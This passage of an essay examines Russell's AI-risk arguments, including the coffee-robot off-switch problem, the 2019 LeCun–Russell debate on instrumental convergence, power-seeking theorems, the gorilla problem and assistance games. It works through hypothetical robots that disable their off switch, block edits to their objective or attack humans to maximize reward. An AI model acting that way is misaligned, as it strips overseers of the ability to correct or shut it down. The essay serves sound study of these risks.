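Part of the objection still holds, however. If a machine understands people well, its designers can build it to act on what they mean instead of on a formula, an option Midas never had. Russell wants this too. He told Conn that a good robot would have asked Midas whether he meant to include his food, drink and relatives, and then suggested that he point at objects and say a magic word. Such a robot must both understand people and be designed to act on that understanding. Language models have made the understanding much easier to achieve, though some still exploit flaws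 in the measures used to train them.

Pinker's complaint about the engineers is harder to answer because it concerns what people will do. He expected engineers to test a system thoroughly before giving it control of anything. Russell answered that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an arithmetic error, and that testing a machine more powerful than humanity would mean simulating the whole world. This is a reason not to rely on testing alone, but it does not show that engineers would miss a bad objective in the weaker systems they build first, and Russell himself said he expected early warnings.

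### Where the myth misleads

Midas's wish was obviously stupid, which makes the story easy to remember and easy to dismiss. Russell meant that even a careful person cannot write a complete objective, but a listener may conclude that the solution is to hire more careful people. Pinker said he had at first taken some of the examples for spoofs, and he asked whether AI researchers really needed a warning against absurd projects. Russell had to explain that he was describing a way a design can fail, as a nuclear engineer might ask what would happen if molten sodium met water. Russell also said in the same conversation that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, which the image of a starving king does not convey.

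The myth also leaves out the period when optimization helps. Midas is in trouble by his first meal, but the town's budget improves for a while, and some of the harm may come only after years of good results. Some researchers have seen crude objectives work well, and a story in which the wish goes wrong immediately gives them no reason to think it applies to them.

Midas suffers from his own wish, but when a social media company chooses an objective for its platform, much of the harm falls on other people. The company can therefore get exactly what it wants and still hurt them.

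Midas's wish is granted all at once, whereas engineers can usually watch a system work and change its objective. Even Midas gets a second chance in Ovid's version, where the god lets him wash the gift away in a river. The god also grants exactly what Midas asked for, but a trained system may pursue a learned goal that differs from the objective its designers wrote. In that case, even a perfectly specified objective would not be enough to get the intended behavior.

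## The coffee robot and the 2019 dispute with LeCun and Zador

A bad objective does little lasting harm if people can switch the machine off and correct it. Russell argues that a machine built to the standard model has a reason to stop them. His example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so it does better by keeping people away from its off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

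*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, credits him with the line about the coffee. It also cites Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal for a robot. Even a robot indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would keep it from its objective. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same few means, such as staying on and acquiring resources.

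### What the off switch costs the robot

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering one cup of coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 0.01 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it can disable the switch without losing any reward, doing so raises its expected reward to 1. A robot that maximizes expected reward will disable the switch even for this small gain, because its objective gives no weight to anything but the coffee.

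The designers can prevent this by subtracting a penalty c for disabling the switch. In the same calculation, disabling it is then worth 1 − c, so the robot leaves the switch alone whenever c is more than 0.01.

A penalty is less likely to stop the robot from disabling its off switch when the task has no end. Suppose the robot keeps an office supplied with coffee, earns 1 at every step, and has a discount factor of 0.99. With the switch disabled, its total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If there is instead a 0.01 chance after each step that someone switches it off for good, the expected reward is multiplied at each further step by 0.99 for the discount and by another 0.99 for the chance that the robot is still on. The total is then 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50. Disabling the switch therefore gains the robot about 50 points, and a smaller penalty will not prevent it.

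| Task | Switch left alone | Switch disabled | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Endless, discount factor 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 |
| Endless, discount factor 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 909 |

The bottom row is for a more patient robot. With a working switch, its total cannot exceed 100 however patient it is, because someone switches it off after about 100 steps on average. With the switch disabled, the total grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. So although each of these robots has a penalty that is large enough, no single penalty is large enough for all of them.

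These calculations treat the human as a random hazard, like lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, a robot never gains by waiting for a human's permission instead of taking the better of two options, acting at once or switching itself off. Russell's proposed fix drops this assumption, so the robot can learn something about its objective from a person reaching for the switch.

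### An essay about instinct

On 26 September 2019, LeCun and Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two evolved together in primates, whose intelligence helped them gain social rank and reproduce. But intelligence is only a means, and it doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent and largely solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

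LeCun and Zador did see dangers in AI. They expected people to turn it into weapons, and they worried about lost jobs and rising inequality. They thought fear of a Terminator-style takeover distracted from these dangers.

The essay is a good answer to the films, but it doesn't address the coffee robot, which has no instincts and disables its off switch because of a difference of 0.01. Russell could accept nearly all of the essay's claims about evolution. He could even accept that intelligence serves whatever goals people set, since he worries that it would serve badly chosen goals too well.

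### The toy problem

LeCun linked to the essay on Facebook, and the argument took place in the comments. Ben Pace copied the discussion to a forum, with light edits, under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Elliot Olds began by pointing out that power and survival help with almost any goal. He wrote that a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, and that he had never seen LeCun address this.

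Russell then described a toy Markov decision process in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" in it has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off. The agent has a button that switches off the human, and the optimal solution is to press it. Russell stressed that this required "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions". He added that nobody could address the point because it was a simple mathematical observation.

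The observation is correct. The agent gets 1 by pressing the button and 0.99 by leaving it alone, and pressing it scores higher whenever there is any chance of a switch-off. But the example only proves that such a case exists. In it, pressing the button has no penalty and always works, and the objective leaves out the human's life. A robot would not press the button if it valued that life at more than a hundredth of a cup of coffee.

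Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun was already annoyed by a Vanity Fair interview in which Russell had called LeCun's view that machines would have no self-preservation instinct "simply and mathematically false", and said that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". Russell had also claimed in the interview that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve its own existence, which is a much broader claim than his toy problem supports. The toy problem can be sound even if the broader claim is false, and some of the replies to Russell address only one of them.

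### LeCun's five replies

LeCun replied with five reasons to think people could protect themselves against badly designed machines. He then said he did understand instrumental convergence, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards.

His first reason was that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, so people can turn it off then. This doesn't answer the toy problem, because the robot disables the switch, or the human, before it delivers anything. But it does refute the claim about any goal whatsoever, because a robot that has finished its only task loses nothing by being turned off. It also points to a real safety measure. Designers can make the problem much easier by keeping tasks short and finite, since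 the incentive in the endless task is about 5,000 times as large as the incentive for one cup. The reply assumes that staying on remains only a means to the coffee. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how training could instead produce a system that confuses steps toward a goal with the goal itself. Such a system may come to treat self-preservation as an end, in which case it would still resist being turned off after the coffee had arrived.

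LeCun's second reason was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He later compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes cause deaths. This is his best answer to the toy problem, where any penalty above 0.01 is a sufficient safeguard. Russell's mathematics is still correct, but it applies only to a machine that nobody has reason to build.

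The safeguard term is a weaker answer to the general claim, because it is also part of a written objective. Its size has to suit the task. A penalty of 1 is a hundred times what the single cup needs, but about a fiftieth of what the endless task needs. The designers also have to decide what counts as disabling the switch, and they can leave things out here just as they can in the original objective. If they penalize only cutting the wire, the robot can still lock the office door or persuade the owner that everything is fine.

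Third, LeCun said that one would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. Editing the objective helps only if the machine does not prevent the edit, and the calculation is the same as before. If there is a 0.01 chance that someone will edit the robot's objective while it is on its way to the kitchen, making it abandon the coffee, blocking the edit raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 1.

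Some philosophers dispute that a rational machine must protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it still has. That may be right about what counts as irrational, but a machine that scores each action by its present reward function will still count a change to that function as a loss.

LeCun's remaining reasons concerned how people could defeat such a machine. Even the most intelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack, he wrote, and a virus can kill someone far more intelligent than itself. He also argued that a second machine built solely to neutralize the first would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

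These replies change the toy problem by making resistance risky. If a guardian is certain to stop the robot, the robot gains nothing by touching the switch. But LeCun offered no evidence that a guardian would succeed "every time", and the guardian would also be a powerful machine with an objective that somebody had to write. Guarding is also an endless task, and the incentive to stay on is largest for endless tasks.

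### Is attacking humans optimal?

Zador agreed with most of this but questioned whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, people may retaliate or may have built well-armed robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans is almost never the best strategy.

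Zador's point about retaliation is strong when the task is a single cup of coffee. Suppose an attack carries a chance d that others destroy the robot before it scores anything. Attacking is then worth 1 − d, compared with 0.99 for leaving the human alone, so attacking is better only if d is below 0.01. Few robots could be that confident of surviving. In the endless task, though, a successful attack secures 100 points and leaving the human alone is worth about 50, so attacking is better until the chance of destruction reaches about one half. The threat of retaliation therefore protects people much less well when a machine has a great deal at stake.

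Russell answered sarcastically that, by that reasoning, two plus two presumably doesn't equal four, because the sum would be different if one of the twos were a three. He meant, correctly, that Zador had changed the problem instead of finding an error in it. He also noted that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he is trying to avoid. The force field spares the human's life but still leaves people with no control over the robot.

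Zador replied with a different equation. He wrote that someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, but that this isn't a natural answer. He thought people imagine killing because it is one of the main solutions humans fall back on. This is a fair criticism of the violent imagery, which Russell himself put into the example. It is weaker against the underlying claim, because Russell needs only the milder outcome, in which nobody dies and nobody can intervene.

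### "That's what we are doing, all the time"

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a coffee robot that could kill people without also giving it priorities that put human life above coffee. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies are under strong pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough.

In his answer to Rossi, Russell turned from the toy problem to the AI profession. "That's what we are doing, all the time," he wrote. He blamed the standard model ("check the textbook!") and gave as examples social media platforms that maximize clicks, photo-labelling systems that minimize total errors, and fossil fuel companies that maximize profit. He saw no hope of working out the right objective beforehand and building it in, and concluded that "we need to change the way we do AI".

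These examples show competent people deploying wrong objectives, but they don't show a machine obstructing its own correction. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing click-throughs several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this supported his point, though he also called it fortunate that Facebook had been able to reset the objective. He thought people still could not switch the platform off, but the obstacle he named was a corporation designed to maximize profit, which could prevent a shutdown without any algorithm protecting itself.

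Russell later told 80,000 Hours that LeCun himself had admitted the objective was wrong. If Russell meant this exchange, he remembered it as more favorable to his argument than it was. In Pace's copy, Russell asks why Facebook stopped and immediately answers the question himself. LeCun replies that the story is unremarkable, because people correct bad side effects when they emerge.

### Bengio's summary

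Partway through, Bengio set out each side's position and reduced the dispute to whether people can handle misaligned objectives. He wasn't sure, but thought it reasonable to expect that they will be able to. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of fixing the problem, a figure neither side had offered, while Russell would not take such a risk with humanity's existence. On this generous reading, both sides could accept the same facts and differ only about how much risk to tolerate. Bengio also worried that people would deliberately use AI to gain power, which would not require superintelligence.

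Zador agreed with much of the summary, including that value alignment is unsolved. He still thought killer robots distracted from more serious issues.

LeCun replied that humanity had been fixing misaligned values for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws punish theft. Societies also use laws to control corporations and governments, which he regarded as superhuman entities. He argued that machines should be even easier to correct, because people can modify their objectives directly. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that handlers could teach a machine to behave without reprogramming it.

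Laws are a useful precedent because a fine works like the penalty in the coffee sums, except that offenders are only sometimes fined. If the authorities catch one offence in ten, a fine must be ten times the gain to deter it. For the endless task, that means about 500 points instead of 50. The fine must also be enforceable, and LeCun admitted that law sometimes fails against corporations and governments, which he called a more immediate existential threat than AI. Russell used fossil fuel companies to make the same point against him. When LeCun wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", Russell asked whether anyone had explicitly designed climate change.

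LeCun also complained that the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels" because they lacked even the beginnings of a design for autonomous and reasonably intelligent machines. Russell called this a very weak argument because one need not know how future systems will achieve their objectives better to see that it will be a problem if they do. LeCun answered that essentially no existing AI system was autonomous. He said developers train a system in advance to optimize an objective, and it then carries out its task without regard to that objective, so it cannot spontaneously depart from what it learned. This was a better reply than his remark about angels, because the coffee-robot calculations apply to a machine that compares actions by their effect on its reward, which a photo labeller does not do. But LeCun was describing the systems of 2019, and Russell's claim was about what would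 happen if researchers built more capable ones to the same plan.

Bengio shared some of Russell's concern. He liked Russell's approach of considering uncertainty as well as objectives, and he thought it was not too early to start. Like LeCun, he thought the issue was quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media, and he expected machines that could defeat people's safeguards only in the more distant future. He and Russell may also have had slightly different ideas in mind. Bengio described a machine that is uncertain about the consequences of its actions and avoids those that might hurt people. Russell's machine is also uncertain about what people want, which is the part he considers new.

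Near the end, LeCun listed points on which he and Russell might agree: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, must do so whenever bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to train minor aspects of them. He thought they might disagree about the risk of accidentally building systems with bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable objectives" that were powerful enough to threaten humanity. This is very close to their real disagreement, since Russell uses the coffee robot to explain how objectives could become un-modifiable.

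### The missing environment

Alexander Turner, then working on a theory of instrumental convergence, later reviewed the exchange under his online name, TurnTrout. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he found the whole debate badly confused. He wrote that nobody had realized they should be debating a probability. To do so, they would first have to fix a task environment that represents the real world and state their beliefs about what objective the machine may have. They could then ask how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine learns to seek it.

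The coffee-robot calculations support him. Whether resistance benefits the robot depends on the length of the task, the penalty and the chance of retaliation. Russell chose values that made resistance worthwhile and Zador chose values that didn't, but neither said which were realistic.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to replace the chosen examples with a theorem. It cites LeCun and Zador for the view that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating machines as if they were human, and it shows that the tendency to seek power can arise without human-like drives. Suppose a very patient robot can end up permanently in any of ten conditions, one of which is being off, and its reward function assigns each condition a different reward. Among all the ways to distribute those ten rewards, being off receives the highest reward in only a tenth.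 In the other nine-tenths, the best policy avoids shutdown. If there were only two conditions, off and one other, the cases would split evenly and there would be no tendency. The result therefore comes from the structure of the environment, specifically from how many more conditions the robot can settle in while it is on.

This supports Olds's "almost any goal" better than Russell's "any goal whatsoever", but LeCun could still reply that designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power. In his review, Turner likewise credits the essay with raising a good question: since people choose the objective, why must it be one that makes power worth seeking?

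Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the same weakness. He imagines replacing the single "off" condition with a large network of harmless states, where a machine can count sheep forever but never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering the network. He argues that either the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible machine would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states reveals little about what it would do. Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he cares about other things too.

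Thorstad's objections are strong against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. They do not show that designers will succeed in giving machines those other concerns, and he does not claim that training is perfect. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which draws on the same theorems, accepts that they describe tendencies across many possible goals rather than the behavior of any particular machine. It leaves open whether today's trained systems internally represent shutdown as something to avoid.

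Turner has since become more sceptical of his own starting point. In a note added to the review, he calls it a misconception that reward functions specify a machine's goals. Reward changes a system during training, but the trained system need not pursue it. This view is closer to LeCun's remark that trained systems carry out their tasks without regard to the objective.

### A sharper disagreement, and no converts

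The exchange tested Russell's message unusually directly, because eminent researchers answered him in public and in technical terms. The disagreement became more precise as it went on. LeCun and Zador began by discussing instincts and testosterone, and by the end LeCun was discussing which parts of an objective people should be able to change and how quickly. This shift was not entirely due to Russell, since LeCun said he had been recommending trainable objectives in talks for several years.

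None of the main participants visibly changed his mind. LeCun still thought that accidental existential threats were unlikely, Zador still preferred to discuss other risks, and Russell made no concession about how widely his toy problem applied. Turner also doubted that anyone's views had changed significantly. Bengio was the most receptive, but he seems to have been so from the start, and his later public warnings about AI are not evidence that this conversation persuaded him.

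Russell's manner probably didn't help. Calling a point trivial and unanswerable works only if the opponent disputes that exact point, and LeCun mostly disputed whether it mattered. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a forum post written in response, argues that the example makes readers think of two machines at once: a simple device for which killing the human is just another available action, and a general-purpose servant that understands the English sentence "fetch the coffee" and so must already understand many things nobody spelled out. The post suggests that some safeguards might come with that understanding. Commenters objected that such a servant would optimize something like satisfying requests, which could also be dangerous. A later reply gave advice that still seems sound, that someone with Russell's views would be wise not to call the opposition stupid, since the reasoning about such a servant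 is subtle.

The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reproduced the toy problem and all five of LeCun's reasons, but its headline still used the killer-robot imagery that both sides had disowned.

Both positions still had defenders in 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, told Quanta Magazine for *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) took the opposite side, and its title names the same film computer that LeCun and Zador had used in 2019.

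## The gorilla problem: living beside something more intelligent

The coffee robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, but whether it could do so depends on how capable it is compared with them. Russell's other well-known image, the gorilla problem, is about that difference in capability.

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the genetic line that led to humans. Gorillas now have, in his words, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

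The biology is a little imprecise, because those ancestors were ours too. Gorillas split from the line that led to humans and chimpanzees about ten million years ago, according to Mail & Guardian's *Ape genes show we have gorillas in our midst* (2012), so they are our cousins rather than our ancestors. But gorillas do depend on human decisions in which they have no say. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and Information Matters reports that conservation has since brought them back to around 1,000.

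Russell argues that humans control other species because humans are more intelligent, so control may pass to machines if they become substantially more intelligent than humans. Machines could harm humans without hating them, just as most of the people who harmed gorillas had nothing against them. The argument also doesn't require predicting what the machines would do. Russell said on the Mindscape podcast that chimpanzees a few thousand years ago would have struggled to work out what humans would eventually do to them. He thought the details hardly mattered once a species had given up control to another that didn't care about it.

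### Turing, Good and an older worry

The worry is older than electronic computers. In 1847 Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, wrote that calculating machines might find a way to fix their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) described a country that destroyed its machines for fear they would come to rule people.

Alan Turing cited Butler in a Manchester lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He thought that thinking machines, once built, would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as expecting it within a millennium if it came at all.

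I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, explained in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) how the difference in intelligence might grow quickly. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

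Russell points out that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition about docility. He finds the explosion plausible but not certain, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. The gorilla problem doesn't depend on an explosion, because humans took millions of years to surpass gorillas in intelligence. An explosion would mainly deprive people of the time to correct a mistake.

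People who shared this worry disagreed about what to do. Butler's characters destroyed their machines, but Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Russell thinks the nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War had alarmed Good. The roboticist Hans Moravec was content for machines to take over, and looked forward to "unhuman superminds" whose affairs would be as far above human concerns as ours are above those of bacteria. Russell objects that nothing of value would be happening if no conscious beings were left.

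### Why Russell moves on to Midas

The comparison with gorillas does not explain how people would lose control, so it gives an engineer nothing to fix except the machine's intelligence. Russell writes that if the uneasy feeling were all we had to go on, the only plausible response would be to try to ban the development of general-purpose, human-level AI.

Russell considers such a ban and then sets it aside. Like most AI researchers, he recoils from giving up a way to understand the human mind and a chance to build a far better civilization. He estimates that human-level AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars and expects that companies and governments would keep pursuing it regardless. He also thinks the research would be hard to police. Much of it happens on whiteboards, nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid, and work on game playing or travel planning often produces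 techniques with much wider uses. He concludes that if a ban is the only solution, the gorilla problem "isn't going to be solved".

These reasons suggest that a ban would be costly and difficult to enforce, but they don't show that the fear is mistaken. Russell also describes restrictions that have worked. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and more than fifty countries later prohibited inheritable changes to the human genome. He thinks AI is harder to restrict than embryo editing, which is easy to identify, needs specialized equipment, and already falls under medical regulation. That contrast has weakened since 2019 because developers train the most capable models in data centers, which are much easier to find than research on a whiteboard.

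Russell then turns to Wiener and King Midas. He says the only approach likely to work is to understand why better AI might be bad, and his answer is that people cannot state their purposes correctly and completely. Researchers can work on that problem by changing what a machine tries to achieve and how sure it is about its objective, even if they can't do much about being less intelligent than some future machine.

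The order matters because readers who stop at the gorilla problem have read only the argument for a ban. Russell complains that researchers take any mention of risk as a call to ban their work, but he admits that this might be fair if the gorilla problem were the only case for risk. He also prepares readers well before the gorilla problem appears in the fifth chapter. In the first chapter he says that his concern does not come from "some vague fear of being superseded". As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) observed, he builds his case from present-day systems such as Facebook and self-driving cars, and discusses the far future only when he has to.

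Russell claims that solving the King Midas problem "also solves the gorilla problem", because a machine with the right aims would never be in conflict with people. The intelligence gap between humans and mountain gorillas, for example, is the same today as it was in the 1980s, but the gorillas' prospects have improved because enough people wanted them to survive.

Even so, a gorilla in a well-run reserve lives at the discretion of its wardens. Russell defined the gorilla problem in terms of supremacy and autonomy, and machines that looked after people very well might leave them little to decide. He could reply that people want to run their own lives, so a machine that served all their preferences would let them. That is a good reply, but it makes autonomy one more thing that an objective can leave out. It also would not remove a discomfort that Turing described on BBC radio in 1951. He said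 that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" even if we could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

The King Midas problem can arise without the gorilla problem. A program that maximizes clicks can do harm even if it is far less intelligent than the people who use it.

### How far the comparison holds

Gorillas did not choose humans' aims, test early versions of us or decide whether to create us. A Taipei Times (2024) commentary on the gorilla problem notes that their ancestors gave rise to the human line by chance, whereas people are developing AI themselves. Russell makes a similar point when he compares superintelligent AI to the arrival of an alien civilization and adds that people have some say over AI. This difference is a reason for hope, but only to the extent that designers can give machines the right aims, so a critic who relies on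 it must still address the King Midas problem.

Humans harmed gorillas largely by competing with them for land, clearing their forests for farming. Machines don't need farmland, so they may have less reason to push people aside. Russell answers that money and computing power are instrumental goals for almost any machine, and that acquiring them without limit would bring it into conflict with people. This argument is much weaker for machines with small tasks, since a robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee has little use for more money or computing power. But machines could also do harm without competing for anything. In one of Russell's examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and the chemical reaction it sets off uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

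Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, rejects the premise of the comparison. Russell quotes him as saying that intelligence "is not a single dimension", so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell partly agrees. He doubts that general intelligence will ever fit strictly on a linear scale, and he thinks it is meaningless to ask whether the Go program AlphaGo is more intelligent than Google's search engine. But he points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. Kelly's reasoning therefore implies that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does not make chimpanzees any safer from humans.

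The gorilla comparison shows that one species can dominate another without being better at everything. It doesn't show which abilities matter, and these are easy to pick out in hindsight. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any human, but this doesn't give it control over people. Russell gave a more useful description in the New York Times, where he worried about machines that can draw on more information and look further into the future than people can. Those abilities are specific enough for researchers to test, and a machine could have them without having every kind of intelligence.

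The roboticist Rodney Brooks raises a different objection, that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replies, much as he did to Pinker, that problems the goals leave out are "none of its concern". This reply again depends on the King Midas problem.

The hardest objection to answer is that human power over gorillas doesn't come from individual intelligence alone. A person alone in a forest without tools is no match for a gorilla. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists three ways in which people control stronger animals: technology such as spears and tranquilizer guns, strength of numbers, and cunning. Only cunning belongs to an individual brain. Gorilla numbers fell sharply over the last century, when human brains hardly changed but the human population, its technology and its institutions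 grew enormously. A single brilliant machine might therefore be more like the person alone in the forest, facing billions of people with armies, courts and control of the electricity supply.

Russell accepts much of this. He told Mindscape that intelligence is in some sense inherited from culture rather than located in the individual human. He could reply that gorillas lack the intelligence to build their own institutions or take over ours, whereas machines might do both. He also thinks a superintelligent system would more likely draw on a good part of the world's cloud computing than be a single robot, and he points out that Hitler changed the world with words, not physical strength.

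This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. If machines would gain power through human institutions, greater intelligence would not be enough. People would also have to connect the machines to important systems, trust their output or let them make decisions, and they might notice and refuse at any of these points. The authority people give a machine may then matter as much as its intelligence.

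Russell also said on the Mindscape podcast that nature has few good examples of a weaker species controlling a stronger one. That is nearly true by definition if "weaker" means less powerful, but there are some examples if it means less intelligent, since certain parasites alter the behavior of animals with far larger brains. Among humans, a newborn baby gets its parents out of bed several times a night because they care about what it needs. Russell wants this kind of arrangement between people and machines.

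### Accepting the question without the forecast

A researcher who doesn't expect superhuman machines can still accept that if machines made better decisions than people about nearly everything, people might not stay in control. Turing accepted this even though he thought such machines were far off. Russell himself, in 2020, expected AI to reach human level and become seriously risky toward the end of the century, later than most AI researchers did.

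Russell argues that the date when superhuman AI arrives matters less than how long a solution would take. If astronomers detected an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he reasons, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. A sceptic could reply that the astronomers in his example have already calculated the asteroid's path, while nobody has done the equivalent for superhuman AI, so the example should persuade only people who already think the forecast of its arrival has a reasonable chance of being right.

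The same researcher could also agree that people can lose control of a system much less intelligent than they are. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes how airlines first used computers to help make flight schedules, then let them allocate crews and book seats, and now let them reorganize flights after a disruption. On 3 April 2018, a single computer fault delayed or cancelled fifteen thousand flights in Europe. Russell asks whether such a system is still a tool of the people who work with it, or whether they become its tools, supplying it with information and fixing its bugs without understanding how the whole system works. They are still much better off than the gorillas, since an airline can train its staff to do the work and take back some of the decisions.

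## The proposed repair: machines uncertain about the objective

Russell wants to keep machines capable but change what they assume about their objective. He and his colleagues at Berkeley expressed this idea mathematically, which gave researchers who accepted his criticism a problem to work on.

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, repeats the three principles he had suggested in *Human Compatible*:

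1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The principles are guidance for designers, not rules to program into a machine. In a 2016 article for Scientific American, Russell wrote of human "values" where he now writes "preferences". In his 2022 essay, he defines preferences as a ranking of complete futures, including gambles between them, so they cover everything a person cares about. He also uses "behaviour" broadly, to include commands, requests, inaction and the things people have made.

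Under the first principle, the machine has no purpose of its own. One of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics requires a robot to protect its own existence, but Russell told 80,000 Hours that this law is unnecessary. A robot that serves its owner already has a reason to avoid damage, as long as the owner wants a working robot.

### One payoff, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Its players are a human and a robot, and it consists of:

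- the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probability that a pair of actions leads from one state to another
- a set of possible reward parameters, where each parameter θ stands for one thing the human might want
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives both players the same reward for the state s and their two actions
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, and a discount factor

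The human observes θ, which determines the reward, at the start. The robot knows only the probability of each possible value of θ, and it must maximize a reward it cannot observe. Both players see each other's actions, so the robot can update its probabilities from what the human does. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot should conclude that she wants coffee, without starting to want coffee for itself.

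The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, the two players make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52. If the human ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects her to ignore it would learn only that she prefers paperclips. If it had started out considering every θ equally likely, it would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot learns that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this kind of teaching.

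Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than general games of its type, although such planning problems are still very hard.

### Booking a hotel room

Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he counts the off-switch game among the assistance games. In this game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

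In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the game with a numerical example. A robot, Robbie, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average, while switching itself off is worth 0.

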